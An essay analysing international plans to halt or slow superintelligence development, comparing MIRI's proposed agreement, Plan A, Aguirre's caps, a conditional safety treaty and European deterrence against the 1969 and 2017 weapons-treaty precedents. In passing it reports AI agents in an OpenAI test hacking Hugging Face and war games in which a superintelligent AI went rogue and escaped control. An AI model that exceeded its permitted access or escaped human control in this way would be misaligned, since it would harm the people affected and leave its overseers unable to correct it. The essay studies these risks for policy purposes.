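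Members of Congress have asked MIRI which laws would help. In *A Draft of a Treaty, with Annotations*, Yudkowsky and Soares distinguish laws that could pass soon and serve as stepping stones from proposals that would be harder to pass but would address the core of the problem. They say they have much more to offer on the harder proposals. That focus is reasonable, but it leaves few details about the early steps, which today's legislators could act on.

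### From a hotline to a halt

Scher and colleagues sketch a route in six stages, which they call "a hypothetical scenario rather than a recommendation". They don't name any event that would move governments from one stage to the next, so the last column below gives what they seem to assume would do so.

| Stage | What states do on their own | What the United States and China do together | What seems to lead to the next stage |
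|---|---|---|---|
| 1. First transparency | Track chips and AI research; begin work on verification | Declare that they will not be first to use AI cyberattacks on critical infrastructure; share some information | Early exchanges build confidence |
| 2. Regular communication | Other countries volunteer figures on their data centres and large models | Open secure channels; report yearly on their most consequential AI systems; give notice of large training runs | The exchanges work well enough to support firm commitments |
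| 3. Negotiation | Other countries make safety commitments and invest in shared research | Negotiate limits on training, chips and research; test ways to check how chips are used | The tests succeed and the two sides agree terms |
| 4. Agreement | Members enforce the limits at home | Run the council and verify compliance | The halt gives researchers time |

In the fifth stage, the world works on the problems that make superintelligence dangerous, including how to control it and how to stop a few people from using it to seize power. In the sixth, the world builds superintelligence safely.

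The first limits on training come only with the agreement itself, so leading by example plays almost no part. Demonstration does play a part, but the first three stages would show that two rivals can check on each other, not that a country could live with a ban. That could be enough in a trust dilemma but not in a prisoner's dilemma, where some of the disclosures might even make matters worse. A government that learns the size of its rival's next training run may decide that it has fallen behind and needs to speed up.

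The stages also take time, and AI research continues in the meantime. According to Scher and colleagues, the compute needed to reach a given level of ability falls by a factor of three each year. At that rate, in a little over four years, developers could use 10²² FLOP to match a model that now takes 10²⁴. They could then train a model as capable as those the treaty was meant to forbid without anyone's approval. The council could lower its thresholds, but inspectors would have to find smaller and smaller clusters of chips. A December 2025 MIRI analysis suggests that the yearly factor might be as high as 60, in which case the same change would take just over a year.

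Scher (2025), in *What Would it Take to Stop the Development of Superintelligence?*, gives two more reasons to worry about delay. A government that expects inspectors to come for its chips in a year can use that time to hide some of them. Checking a ban on AI research is difficult but feasible while the research depends on a fairly small number of people whom inspectors can interview. Once AI systems do most of the research, inspectors would have to find out what everyone is using existing models for.

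MIRI's publications differ on whether to proceed gradually. A note to the book's treaty acknowledges that states may prefer smaller steps that keep open the option of shutting down AI research later. It advises against this on the grounds that the situation is already out of hand and may not become much clearer before it is too late. Even so, it says MIRI's governance team is working on such proposals in case they help. The six stages are best read as a concession to governments that will not do what MIRI prefers.

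In its 2026 summary of the agreement, MIRI says it doesn't expect countries to leap to a halt "from a standing start". It describes much the same path in fewer steps, ending with other countries joining and the international community trying to persuade the holdouts. MIRI also suggests that governments might be prompted to act by an alarming crisis or near miss, a surge of popular support for regulation, or, most importantly in MIRI's view, a better understanding of the danger among policymakers.

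### Would leaders who understood the danger want a halt?

Scher and colleagues wrote that, as of mid-2025, neither government was worried enough to agree to stop. They believe that leaders would act if they understood the risk, and that even a 10 per cent chance of extinction should be enough. Their main argument is that governments already impose strict safeguards on nuclear power and other industries against accidents that are hundreds of times less likely and would kill far fewer people.

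The comparison is a good reason to think that leaders *should* want a halt, but weaker evidence that they would. Halting AI development could give a rival the chance to dominate the country that halts, a risk that doesn't come with making reactors safer. The 10 per cent figure is also disputable. In a 2023 survey that Scher and colleagues cite, 38 per cent of respondents who had published at top AI conferences gave at least a 10 per cent chance of an outcome as bad as extinction if AI came to outperform humans at everything. A president who asked several experts could easily get a lower number from most of them.

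Accepting the danger has not stopped some heads of AI companies from building AI. Scher and colleagues point out that Dario Amodei of Anthropic has put the chance of a civilisational catastrophe at 10 to 25 per cent, and that Sam Altman of OpenAI and Elon Musk of xAI have described AI in similarly grave terms. Scher and colleagues explain the three men's decision to keep building as a collective action problem, and note that Musk has indicated that he takes part because the race would happen without him. That explanation is plausible, and it fits MIRI's report in late 2026 that AI chief executives and more than a thousand employees had called for a potential industry slowdown. If it is correct, national leaders need both to understand the danger and to believe that other countries will stop.

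In *Wouldn't some nations reject a ban?*, an online supplement to their book, Yudkowsky and Soares answer, "Not if they understand the threat." They argue that a leader who grasped how far anyone is from controlling a superintelligence would see the race as suicide and want to help enforce a treaty. They note that even North Korea, which defied international law to get nuclear weapons, has never used them. If one leader still didn't believe in the danger, an alliance of powers that did could make clear that it would treat any attempt to build superintelligence as a threat to its members' survival.

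Yudkowsky and Soares concede that a reckless state might go ahead if it thought AI had a 95 per cent chance of bringing wealth and power and a 5 per cent chance of killing everyone. By the W/(W + D) formula, a state with those odds should stop only if it considers catastrophe at least 19 times as bad as winning is good. If the chance of catastrophe were 10 per cent, the threshold would be 9 times. These thresholds are close enough that if 5 per cent would leave some governments willing to gamble, 10 per cent probably would too. For Yudkowsky and Soares's answer to work, leaders would need to go well beyond taking the risk seriously and believe something close to the book's own view, that building superintelligence with present methods means almost certain death.

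It is also hard to test, because if a government studied the arguments and carried on regardless, one could always say it had not really understood them. The North Korean example has the same problem as Miotti's comparison with nuclear weapons, since North Korea did build them. The alliance could pressure a mid-sized holdout, but it would not exist if the United States or China rejected the ban.

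### Rivals who became allies

MIRI's *The Coalition* (2025) compares the agreement to a defensive military coalition and lists seven historical examples as evidence that a serious enough threat can bring enemies together.

| Coalition | Rivals on the same side | Common enemy | Years |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hellenic League | Athens and Sparta | Persia | 481–479 BC |
| Holy League | Venice and Spain | Ottoman Empire | 1571–1573 |
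| Crimean War alliance | Britain and France | Russia | 1854–1856 |
| Allies, First World War | Russia and Japan | Central Powers | 1914–1918 |
| Allies, Second World War | Western powers and the Soviet Union | Axis | 1939–1945 |
| Second United Front | Chinese Nationalists and Communists | Japan | 1936–1946 |
| Coalition against ISIS | The United States and, in a parallel campaign, Iran | ISIS | 2014–2019 |

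These cases do show that hostility between Washington and Beijing need not rule out cooperation. The Nationalists and Communists suspended a decade-long civil war, a worse starting point than current US-China relations. Some of the alliances also required enormous sacrifices. MIRI notes that the Second World War, at its peak, cost the United States more than 40 per cent of its annual GDP, far more than MIRI expects a halt to cost.

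In each case, though, the enemy was a foreign army, usually one that was already attacking. The Soviet Union had a non-aggression pact with Germany from 1939 and joined the Allies only after Germany invaded it in 1941. States would have to agree to a halt before any attack, because a superintelligence that had escaped control might leave them no time to form an alliance. Unlike Athens, which had no comparable reason to want a Persian victory, they would also have to act against their own companies and give up something they hoped to use themselves.

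None of the seven coalitions lasted more than ten years, while MIRI thinks a halt may have to last for decades. MIRI points out that coalitions last only as long as the threat does. The threat from superintelligence would remain until researchers learned to control it, but a successful halt would keep people from seeing the danger. After ten quiet years, a new government could conclude that the danger had been exaggerated.

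MIRI also lists only coalitions that formed. Estimating how often a common threat unites rivals would require counting the failures too, such as the Greek cities that sided with Persia. MIRI's cases therefore show that such an alliance is possible, but they are little evidence of how likely it is. MIRI grants that critics could say the threat from AI is not clear, external or defeatable, and replies that the threat should become clearer with time, "hopefully" soon enough.

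The same essay relaxes one of the plan's conditions. MIRI finds it plausible that only one of the two powers will be fairly confident that superintelligence would kill everyone, while the other will have only enough doubt to hesitate. The convinced power could then do much of the persuading and would have strong reason to offer concessions.

### Would nearly all other states follow?

Scher and colleagues point mostly to influence to support their claim that the US and China together could attract "nearly all other states". The two countries lead in AI, and MIRI adds that most countries with many advanced chips depend heavily on one or both of them for trade and technology. Members would get benefits such as access to computing power, and states that stayed out would face trade restrictions.

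The claim that most states would follow is easier to believe than the one about leaders, because it depends less on changing minds. Few governments could risk defying the US and China at once, and most have no superintelligence project to give up. MIRI's November 2025 post on states outside the agreement gives several reasons they might still hesitate. The cost of monitoring non-members would be highest per member at the start, when few members must watch many outsiders, and small countries would feel it most. Companies facing tougher rules than foreign competitors would lobby their governments to stay out, and that reluctance could spread. MIRI proposes that the founders and other large economies pay for most of the early monitoring, so that joining becomes cheaper over time.

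The two-member council may also create a difficulty, because countries such as France, Russia and India would be accepting limits that the United States and China could change without them. Scher and colleagues recognise that the permanent members of the Security Council and other strong states will join only if it suits their security and economic interests, and they leave further seats to negotiation. But each extra seat would add a veto, which could slow a council that is kept small so that it can act quickly.

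Taiwan needs a special arrangement because it makes most of the world's AI chips and China would be a founding member of the agreement. Scher and colleagues suggest that Taiwan declare itself bound without signing, as it has done with the nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty. That precedent also covers inspections, since Taiwan already admits IAEA inspectors under an agreement with the agency and the United States.

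The same nuclear treaty shows why "nearly all" states may be too few. It has 191 parties, and MIRI wants its agreement to be adopted at least as widely. Yet India, Pakistan and Israel acquired nuclear weapons without joining the treaty, and North Korea did so after leaving it. For states outside the agreement, Scher and colleagues rely on chip controls and, as a last resort, force.

### What would bring Washington and Beijing to the table?

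When the proposed agreement appeared in conference proceedings in July 2026, Scher and colleagues still wrote that the political will for it did not exist. In a talk the year before, Scher had called political will the most obvious missing piece. The plan gives much more detail on what the two governments would sign than on why they would start.

People in AI policy discuss a crisis more than any other trigger, but MIRI's own governance team has cast doubt on it. The team's *Warning Shots for AI Existential Risk* (August 2026) lists the conditions an event would have to meet to provoke effective action. It would have to come early enough, make a strong and sudden impression, surprise people, and lead them to blame AI and turn against its further development.

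Most of the events that might serve as warning shots would fall short in some way. If someone used AI to engineer a pandemic, investigators might never establish AI's role, just as they have not settled the origin of COVID-19, and governments would want better AI to develop treatments. A cyberattack on a power grid would be easier to blame on AI, but the most likely response would be to spend more on AI for defence. If AI made an army much more effective, other armies would want the same. The team concludes that there may well be no warning shot that produces an adequate response. *Will there be warning shots?*, another supplement to the book, is less certain about whether such events will happen but says the world is not ready to make full use of them.

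One recent event moved governments a little without a disaster. According to ChinaFile's *Are There Any Good Ideas for AI Governance?*, the release of Anthropic's Mythos model, which has hacking abilities, seems to have "spooked" American officials into opening a dialogue with China on AI guardrails. This supports MIRI's view that political will can appear quickly. But Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent described the aim of the talks as keeping powerful models away from non-state actors, which both governments can pursue while developing such models as fast as they like. The talks resemble the first stage of MIRI's path but show no sign yet of leading to the third.

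MIRI's *Promising Signals on AI Governance from China* (2026) collects statements by Chinese officials and scientists. In July 2026 President Xi Jinping called for measures "to forestall loss of control" and for laws, monitoring and emergency systems to keep AI under human control. In September China's main AI standards body warned that AI was showing signs of improving itself and might develop beyond what people could foresee or control. China's ambassador to the UN said in 2023 that humanity must be able to press the stop button at critical moments. These statements suggest that Beijing would at least discuss loss of control, but none of the officials proposes to stop developing more powerful AI or accepts a limit on training.

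Several of the statements also favour working through the United Nations. Vice Premier Ding Xuexiang offered to work within a UN framework that included all countries, and the foreign ministry has supported a new international body under the UN. The book's treaty, with its elected council, would suit that position better than an agreement that two powers control. Beijing might still prefer having a veto to having only a vote, but MIRI's memo does not show that it does.

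The United States may be harder to persuade than China. It would have to give up its lead in AI and let Chinese inspectors veto much of the training that remained legal on American soil. China would give up its chance to overtake the United States, but it would no longer have to fear losing the race. An American president would have to fear superintelligence more than the loss of the American lead, and convince Congress and the public to accept the agreement.

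## What do other plans put first?

MIRI's plan doesn't adequately explain why an American president would want a deal. Plan A, which AI Futures Project calls a recommendation and not a prediction, assumes that the United States would want one. *Introducing Plan A*, an essay by a contributor to the scenario, explains that the United States makes only good choices in it, while other governments follow their own interests and try to thwart the Americans when doing so benefits them. The scenario is therefore more informative about what China might accept than about what would persuade the American government to seek a deal.

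Plan A and three other proposals begin differently, but each has to explain which state moves first, what that state gives up, why a second state would join, and what happens to states that refuse.

### Plan A: two rivals slow down together

Plan A is a slowdown with a pause near the end. In the early 2030s companies keep training more capable AI, but under a ceiling that the United States and China raise together. In the mid-2030s they pause at about the level of the best human experts and use those systems for safety research. Superintelligence follows in about 2040, though the pause can continue if the safety problems remain unsolved. *Introducing Plan A* argues that the two countries should not simply stop, because such agreements tend to collapse and they should use the time before theirs does.

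Neither country slows down first. An American president proposes the deal, China accepts, and both submit to the same checks, which have three parts.

1. **New chips.** The two governments order the few companies that design or make AI chips to supply licensed customers only, and send inspectors to make sure they do.
2. **Existing chips.** Most are in data centres too large to hide. Sales records from companies such as Nvidia and TSMC lead to most of the others. The team estimates that the two countries could find 98.5 per cent of all chips.
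3. **Declared sites.** Each country moves its chips into licensed data centres. Monitoring equipment there shows what the chips are doing, and the other country's auditors make sure that nobody has tampered with it.

The equipment would take one or two years to get ready. According to 80,000 Hours, it would cost less than $10 billion at first and then raise the price of each new data centre by up to 1 per cent. Companies would also publish logs of their research as it happened, though not the models themselves. Kokotajlo prefers this to monthly inspections because a company could do a lot between visits, and because a few government auditors would be more likely than rival companies to mistake dangerous training for harmless safety work.

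That leaves 1.5 per cent of the chips. The team assumes that China hides as many as it can and uses them to build military AI, and calculates that a secret project of that size would need more than a decade to gain a decisive advantage. This is one of the less certain numbers in the plan, and in *additional research for plan a* the team says that its members had different intuitions about covert projects and that it remains substantially uncertain.

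Kokotajlo responds to people who think a small hidden project could succeed much sooner. If a tiny share of the world's chips could produce superintelligence in two years, he argues, the big American companies could do it in months, and the world would be in even more danger without a deal. This is a good argument for seeking a deal, but it doesn't make the deal easier to verify.

The most useful national measure in Plan A is for each government to know where its own chips are. Kokotajlo worries that smuggling could leave China unable to account for its chips even if it wanted an agreement, and the Americans would then suspect a secret project. Counting chips at home would let two willing governments prove that they had slowed down, but it would not persuade another government to do so.

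### What each side would be giving away

The United States would give up its lead and its companies' research secrets. Kokotajlo thinks it should agree anyway, because it could otherwise lose control of AI, go to war with a frightened rival, or face a struggle at home over who commands the superintelligence. He expects the struggle at home to matter even to officials who dismiss the risk of losing control, since most of them would not end up in command.

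A deal would give China an enforced tie in a race it is losing. But Kokotajlo doubts that Chinese leaders see it that way yet. He thinks they probably don't take loss of control very seriously and believe time is on their side. A deal would appeal to them once they concluded that their shortage of computing power would keep them behind. He guesses that the United States is less likely than China to want a deal, because a country in the lead is tempted to keep going.

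Friedman argues in *AI 2040 Mistakes Technical Legibility for Political Feasibility* that the plan avoids the real bargaining problem. Access to American algorithms and time to catch up would attract China to a deal, but Washington would be least willing to concede them. If the deal preserved the American lead instead, Beijing would see it as containment. Better inspection can't fix this, because the two governments would be arguing about how much power each should have, not about whether the other was cheating.

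In some of the roughly 100 war games run by Kokotajlo's team, players overcame such differences, and the American and Chinese sides agreed to unplug their data centres. Usually they did so too late, after a superintelligent AI had gone rogue. In Axios' *First look* at the plan, Kokotajlo said it was still worth recommending what would be good, even though the audience probably would not listen. The team puts the chance of something like Plan A happening at 5 to 20 per cent.

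### If the deal breaks down

Other countries would join within a year or two. They would get data centres, access to AI and a share of the wealth it generates, but hardly any say in the rules. *Introducing Plan A* treats their membership as a nice gesture, since no other country can do much with AI. Kokotajlo considers membership necessary for any country with a large AI programme or an important part of the chip supply chain, and expects latecomers to be "roped in too, one way or another". He admits the scenario is vague about how those negotiations would go.

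The plan is much more specific about what happens if the United States or China defects. Each would be able to destroy the data centres that the other had built since the deal began. New chips could need a regular code from the rival country to keep working. The United States could also build its data centres in Mongolia, and China could build in Canada, so that either country could seize the other's sites without bombing its home territory.

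Forethought's *Plan A's problem with dry tinder* shows how much depends on this threat. Under Plan A, computing power grows about a hundredfold by 2033 and another hundredfold by 2040, while the countries hold back improvements in software. AI Futures Project itself estimates that ten times as much computing power makes an intelligence explosion, in which AIs rapidly build better AIs, about five times as fast. An explosion that would have taken a year before this growth would take about two weeks if the deal collapsed in 2033, and less than a day in 2040. Destroying the new chips would undo most of that speed-up, but a defector could still immediately start using the algorithms that companies had published and were not allowed to use.

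### Kokotajlo's second thoughts

Since publishing the plan, Kokotajlo has come to think that the United States should regulate AI at home first. The researcher Richard Ngo criticised the scenario for assuming that domestic AI issues would matter less than rivalry with China, and Kokotajlo agreed that it was too "DC-brained". Many Americans already want regulation whatever China does. In the revised sequence, the United States would pass its own rules, watch how China responded, and propose a deal if China raced ahead.

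He suggests making the leading companies spend 80 per cent of their computing budget on customers and 20 per cent on research and training, which he thinks now take about half. He guesses that this would slow progress by 25 to 50 per cent. He argues that it would also slow China, because Chinese companies copy American ideas, train on the output of American models and probably benefit from espionage.

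This mechanism differs from example, demonstration, trade terms and coercion because China would slow down without deciding to. It also suggests that a unilateral measure would put the leader at less of a disadvantage than most people in the debate assume, because a rival that relies on copying can catch up with a leader that slows down but will find it harder to overtake. The effect would weaken as Chinese companies reached the frontier and had less left to copy, and it would give Beijing no reason to sign an agreement. Kokotajlo calls these ideas tentative.

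### *Keep the Future Human*: caps and liability at home

Aguirre's *Keep the Future Human* (2025) proposes a halt that starts with domestic law. It would cap the training of any one model at 10²⁷ FLOP and the speed at which anyone could run one at 10²⁰ operations per second. The training cap is 1,000 times as high as MIRI's, so a country that adopted it alone would give up much less, and a rival would therefore learn little from its adoption. A government can easily ban what nobody is doing yet, and no publicly known model had used that much compute when Aguirre proposed the cap.

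The liability rules would affect companies sooner. Developers would be strictly liable for harm done by systems that combined autonomy, generality and high capability, so victims would not have to prove negligence. Victims could also recover full damages from any one of the companies responsible. Less dangerous systems would remain under ordinary liability law, giving companies a financial reason to build Tool AI instead.

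Such rules could apply to foreign companies that wanted to sell in the country, even without a treaty. They would have little effect on a secret military project, which has no customers. They are also a poor deterrent to the worst outcomes, because nobody could sue after human extinction, and a company can't pay for a catastrophe whose damages exceed the company's worth.

The international step comes afterwards. Aguirre expects the United States and China to accept similar limits out of self-interest, since an AI that nobody can control would not make either of them more powerful. Features built into the chips would help enforce the caps. His plan has the same weakness as ControlAI's, because it depends on the second government believing that it could not control the technology either.

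### The Conditional AI Safety Treaty: stopping only when a model fails

*International Agreements on AI Safety* (Scholefield, Martin and Barten, 2025) proposes a Conditional AI Safety Treaty, under which government AI safety institutes would test each model above a compute threshold several times during development. The institutes would have access to the model's inner workings as well as its answers. If they found an unacceptable risk, the state would have to make the developer pause. Companies could otherwise continue, so the treaty might never halt any development.

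The United States and China would both have to join the treaty, so neither would go first. Signing would require little of them beyond opening their companies to auditors. The larger sacrifice would come later, when a government might have to stop its most valuable project just as it was about to succeed.

In the RAND model, this is a sensible time to ask for restraint, because high potential harm makes the race a trust dilemma. But both governments have to believe the finding. Scholefield and colleagues note that an institute may be able to examine closely only the models developed in its own country, so other countries would have to accept its results. Beijing, for example, would have to trust an American institute's finding that an American model was safe. China has no official institute, although five Chinese institutions together do similar work.

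The tests may not justify that much trust. Scholefield and colleagues report that the UK's institute has said evaluations cannot currently certify a system as safe. They suggest that developers could also have to show that risks stay below a set level, as in other dangerous industries. American nuclear regulators, for example, aim to keep the chance of damage to a reactor's core below one in 10,000 per year. It is hard to see how anyone could calculate a comparable figure for a new AI model from tests that can't establish whether it is safe.

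Scholefield and colleagues give national measures a supporting role. Governments could already require security audits, make cloud companies identify their customers, and collect reports of harm caused by AI. The group considers these reports crucial because people may respond only to harm that has already happened. It favours trade incentives and sharing the benefits of AI to attract more treaty members. Its list of treaty provisions contains no penalty for states that stay out.

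### Multi-sovereign deterrence: Europe goes first

A 2026 proposal for "multi-sovereign" deterrence would have France, the UK and the EU, or any other willing group, act first. It eventually aims for an international organisation that would gather most of the world's frontier computing power in a few secure sites and develop AI there. About 30 per cent of the members, acting together, could stop the work by switching off the computers, though the plan itself requires neither a halt nor a fixed slowdown. As a last resort, a state with the means could bomb a site, so the sites would be far from cities.

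European states would begin with an open coalition, perhaps as small as Belgium, the Netherlands and Luxembourg. They have three main sources of influence. They hold separate positions in the AI supply chain, which would give them more influence if they used them together. They have better relations with the United States and China than those two have with each other, so they could mediate. France and Britain also have nuclear weapons, which make them harder to intimidate.

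The coalition's members do not lead in AI, so they would give up little of it by going first, but they would put their alliance with the United States at risk. The coalition would announce in advance, in deliberately vague terms, what kinds of AI development it would treat as a threat. A state that ignored the warning would face market restrictions, then cyberattacks and sabotage, and eventually perhaps missile strikes on its data centres. A state that cooperated would share in the technology and avoid that confrontation.

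The proposal predicts that France would probably not start applying this pressure until AI was doing a substantial part of AI research, and it expects the time for cooperation to be running out by then. It also leaves open whether the approach would do more good than harm.

It cites the European Coal and Steel Community, which went from a public proposal in May 1950 to a working common market in 1953, as evidence that cooperation can move quickly. But the six founders joined willingly, and Britain, one of the countries meant to lead this time, stayed out.

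### How many plans need a national measure to draw others in?

Of the six plans in the table, only ControlAI's and Aguirre's depend on national measures to bring other states in. MIRI's agreement, Plan A and the Conditional AI Safety Treaty begin with a joint deal that includes the United States and China, and use national measures mainly to prepare for it. Kokotajlo's revision would put an American law before Plan A, but it would still need a deal to bring China in. Multi-sovereign deterrence starts with a joint deal among a few European states and then relies on pressure. The middle-powers agreement also starts with a joint deal, but among a wider group.

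| Plan | Who moves first | What the first mover gives up | Why a second state would join | What happens to those that refuse |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| **ControlAI** (halt) | Any state, by national law; the United States in the 2026 version | Superintelligence, and in the 2025 version some lesser capabilities | Fear of superintelligence; pressure from states that have already acted | Export controls and sanctions |
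| **Keep the Future Human** (halt) | Any state, by national law | AI above the compute caps | Its own interest in keeping control | Limits built into chips, where they can be enforced |
| **MIRI** (halt) | The United States and China together | Large training runs; for the United States, its lead | Fear of extinction, with proof that the other side has stopped | Trade restrictions and chip controls, then force |
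| **Plan A** (slowdown) | The United States and China together | Research secrecy; for the United States, its lead | An enforced tie for China; less risk of war and loss of control for both | Other states miss the benefits; a founder that defects loses its new data centres |
| **Conditional AI Safety Treaty** (halt if a model fails) | A group that includes the United States and China | Freedom from audits now; possibly a valuable model later | Shared danger, trade and a share of the benefits | No penalty in the proposed provisions |
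| **Multi-sovereign deterrence** (joint development that members can stop) | A European coalition | Safe relations with the United States; later, sole control of its frontier computing | Access to shared AI; fear of confrontation | Market restrictions, then sabotage, then possibly missile strikes |

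## Do other states follow a country that acts first?

ControlAI and Aguirre both expect national bans to bring in other governments, partly by example. A ban could set an example in three ways. Other governments might learn from it that superintelligence is dangerous, or be reassured that the country passing it will not race to build it. The ban might also make restraint respectable, so that a minister elsewhere can propose the same law without looking weak or eccentric. A country may be well placed to achieve one of these effects but unable to achieve another.

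### What each kind of example needs

A foreign government learns something from a ban only if it did not already believe in the danger and treats the ban as evidence of it. The evidence is weak if the country imposing the ban gives up little. If the United States gave up its lead, foreign officials might reason that no country would do that over an imaginary danger. A Canadian ban would be weaker evidence because Canada has much less to give up. A country that is behind could also impose a ban because it wants the leaders to slow down, whether or not the technology is dangerous.

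Only a country that could otherwise race to build superintelligence can reassure its rivals by holding back. If Britain stopped all its AI research, China would be no less worried about the United States. Rivals must also be able to see that the country has stopped, and trust that restarting would take time. Even then, reassurance is enough to get them to hold back too only in a trust dilemma, where each government prefers to hold back if the other does.

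Countries that adopt limits make the idea more respectable elsewhere. This sways politicians who already want limits but fear ridicule or blame for losing a race. The effect depends on how many states have acted and on whether the politicians care what those states think, so middle powers can contribute a good deal. But it tends to change what governments say in public before it changes what they do.

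Two weapons treaties show how other states have responded when some acted first. A leading power moved first in one case, and states without the weapon did in the other. Two cases are too few to establish how often others follow, but they do show where setting an example fails.

### 1969: a leading power gives up a weapon

On 25 November 1969 President Nixon announced that the United States would give up biological weapons and limit its research to defence. He did not make this conditional on Soviet action. Soviet negotiators were then insisting that any treaty on biological weapons also cover chemical ones, but they dropped that demand in March 1971. The Biological Weapons Convention opened for signature in April 1972 and took effect in 1975, and nearly every state has since joined.

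Nixon's renunciation of biological weapons in November 1969 is probably the best precedent for a halt that starts with one country, but other states did not simply follow the United States. Britain had proposed a separate convention on biological weapons in 1968 and presented a draft in July 1969. Nixon endorsed the principles of that draft in his announcement, which removed an obstacle to a treaty that another country had already written. It is less clear why the Soviet position changed in 1971, since a government willing to cheat would give up very little by joining a convention without inspections.

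The Soviet government did cheat. In the early 1970s it began hugely expanding its biological weapons programme, much of it inside a nominally civilian organisation called Biopreparat. Tens of thousands of people eventually worked on it. In 1979 anthrax leaked from a military plant in Sverdlovsk and killed at least 66 people. Russia admitted to the programme only in 1992.

Nixon's decision did little to change what Soviet leaders thought about biological weapons. He had warned that the weapons could have "massive, unpredictable and potentially uncontrollable consequences", which is close to what supporters of a halt say about superintelligence. But some of the Soviet leaders' own scientists were telling them that genetic engineering would make the weapons better.

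The American halt also failed to reassure Soviet officials. Ken Alibek, who became Biopreparat's deputy head, later wrote that he had believed the Americans were running a secret programme until he visited American sites in December 1991. The United States had in fact stopped, but for two decades the people it most needed to convince had no good way to check.

The decision's main effect was to make biological weapons disreputable. No government now openly claims a right to them, and Soviet officials had to hide theirs. The norm was valuable even though the Soviet Union secretly broke it, because the world could survive a hidden Soviet arsenal. A norm against superintelligence would fail if it only drove the work into secrecy, because one hidden project could be enough to cause a catastrophe.

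Nixon's decision also required fairly little sacrifice. The United States had nuclear weapons to deter an attack, its officials doubted that biological weapons would be much use in battle, and a cheap weapon would mostly help poorer enemies. An American president who banned superintelligence would be giving up what many officials see as the greatest prize in technology. Giving up that much would be much better evidence of sincerity than Nixon's decision was, but it also makes a president much less likely to order a ban.

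### 2017: states without the weapon ban it

On 7 July 2017, 122 states voted to adopt the Treaty on the Prohibition of Nuclear Weapons. It took effect in January 2021, after 50 states had ratified it. No nuclear-armed state took part in the negotiations and none has joined. On the day of the vote, the United States, Britain and France said they did not intend ever to join.

The campaign for the treaty began by informing people about what nuclear explosions do to those under them and to surrounding countries, at conferences hosted by Norway, Mexico and Austria in 2013 and 2014. American and British officials attended the last conference, but they already knew what the weapons could do and wanted to keep them because they thought deterrence depended on them. The treaty could not reassure anyone either, because none of its members had nuclear weapons to give up.

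That left the loss of respectability as the only pressure on states to join the treaty banning nuclear weapons. Supporters say that stigma takes decades to work, and they can point to banks and pension funds that have stopped investing in companies that make nuclear weapons. These effects are real, but nuclear-armed governments pay most attention to their rivals and allies, and hardly any of those have joined, including no member of NATO.

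The nuclear ban treaty needed 50 ratifications to enter into force, but none had to come from a nuclear-armed state, so it could become law without binding any country that had the weapon. A halt treaty could have the same problem if it could enter into force without ratification by the United States or China.

### Which case fits which country?

Like the 1969 decision, an American ban on superintelligence could inform and reassure other governments, but only if they could see that American companies had stopped. If the law did not restrict the companies' chips and research, Chinese officials would have to guess what went on inside the laboratories, much as Alibek did.

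A British or Canadian ban would be closer to the 2017 nuclear ban treaty. Most of the 122 states that voted for that treaty gave up nothing new, because they had already promised under the Non-Proliferation Treaty not to acquire nuclear weapons. Britain would be giving up something, because Google DeepMind, one of the world's leading AI developers, has its headquarters there, while Canada has no comparable developer. That would make a British ban better evidence of danger. But Google could move the work to California, in which case the ban would not reassure other states.

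Britain could do more by repeating what it did in 1968 and 1969, when it proposed and then drafted a treaty that a superpower could take up once its own policy changed. A British law could likewise serve as a model, even if no country copied it for years, but it probably would not change American policy. Nixon ordered his review of biological weapons mostly for domestic reasons, including questions from Congress after a nerve-agent test killed thousands of sheep in Utah.

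### Campaigns and bills

No country has yet enacted a ban for others to follow, so the record of 2025 and 2026 can only show whether preliminary steps, such as campaigns, bills and declarations, have spread from one country to another.

ControlAI's campaign won supporters in the British parliament in 2025 and had more than 30 in Canada's by August 2026. ControlAI was briefing politicians in both countries, so the Canadian support isn't clear evidence that Canadian politicians followed British ones. It can tell a Canadian MP how many British politicians have signed up, which may well make signing feel safer, but we can't tell from the totals how much of the support came from this and how much from the briefing itself. A draft bill, like the one ControlAI has written for Britain, also doesn't require a country to give up anything until it passes, so a foreign government can learn from it only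 that some people near the legislature are worried.

The American bill, the Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act, is more ambitious. Senator Bernie Sanders and Representative Greg Casar introduced it in September 2026. According to a November 2026 article in the American magazine Reason, it would outlaw superintelligent AI and systems with certain "precursor" traits, pause advanced AI development and create a Department of Artificial Intelligence. These are domestic measures, so they could influence Beijing only by example. The bill came after the British campaign, but nothing on the public record suggests that the campaign prompted it.

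Reason objected that the bill would criminalise AI that people already use. If so, the bill would be very hard to pass, but it would also be the kind of visible sacrifice that could inform and reassure a rival. In November Casar said that a narrower ban, on recursive self-improvement (AI that builds better AI), was a priority for the next Congress. This ban might pass more easily, but Chinese officials would find it harder to tell whether American companies were obeying it, because much of the research happens on computers that the companies also use for other work.

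### September 2026: statements without followers

Public alarm about AI rose sharply in early September. Jacob Coxon, a researcher who had worked at OpenAI and Anthropic, resigned and accused both companies of "gambling with our lives" (Smith, 2026, *Two missing pieces in the AI safety discussion*). The warnings reached Chinese readers almost immediately. On 10 September, the website of another state newspaper carried a Global Times report on them, which is translated in *2026: US, PRC Press on AI Doomsday Warnings* (Cowhig, 2026). The American news outlet Axios had reported similar fears among three Anthropic researchers only two days earlier. So information can travel from the United States to China without a law to convey it.

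When American executives called for an AI slowdown, the Chinese government first responded with a three-sentence statement dismissing the idea, which Wilkins (2026) covers in *Chinese Government Dismisses Tech Billionaire Calls for an AI Slowdown as "Fear-Mongering"*. This is weak evidence about how Beijing would respond to a ban, because the executives were still running the companies in the AI race and had so far given up nothing to support their appeals.

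The next test came at the United Nations. Aguirre (2026), in *World leaders at the UN call to rein in superintelligence race*, gives the order of events:

- On Monday 21 September a UN-backed scientific panel warned that safeguards were "unravelling", after AI agents in an OpenAI test had hacked Hugging Face, a site where developers share models. Finland and Norway also led a group of 22 countries that day in declaring that people must keep control of AI.
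- On Tuesday Secretary-General António Guterres called for "responsible pacing" of AI, and the French and Finnish presidents pressed for stronger controls. President Trump rejected any international scheme to govern AI.
- On Wednesday the heads of OpenAI, Anthropic and Hugging Face briefed the Security Council and asked for common testing standards and better disclosure of incidents.

The 22-country declaration is the clearest recent attempt to make restraint respectable, and it looks much more like 2017 than 1969. A group of states, most of them not leading AI powers, agreed on a principle, and the next day the leader of the strongest AI power rejected international governance. Members also committed to less than a halt would require, since every AI company already says it intends to keep its systems under human control.

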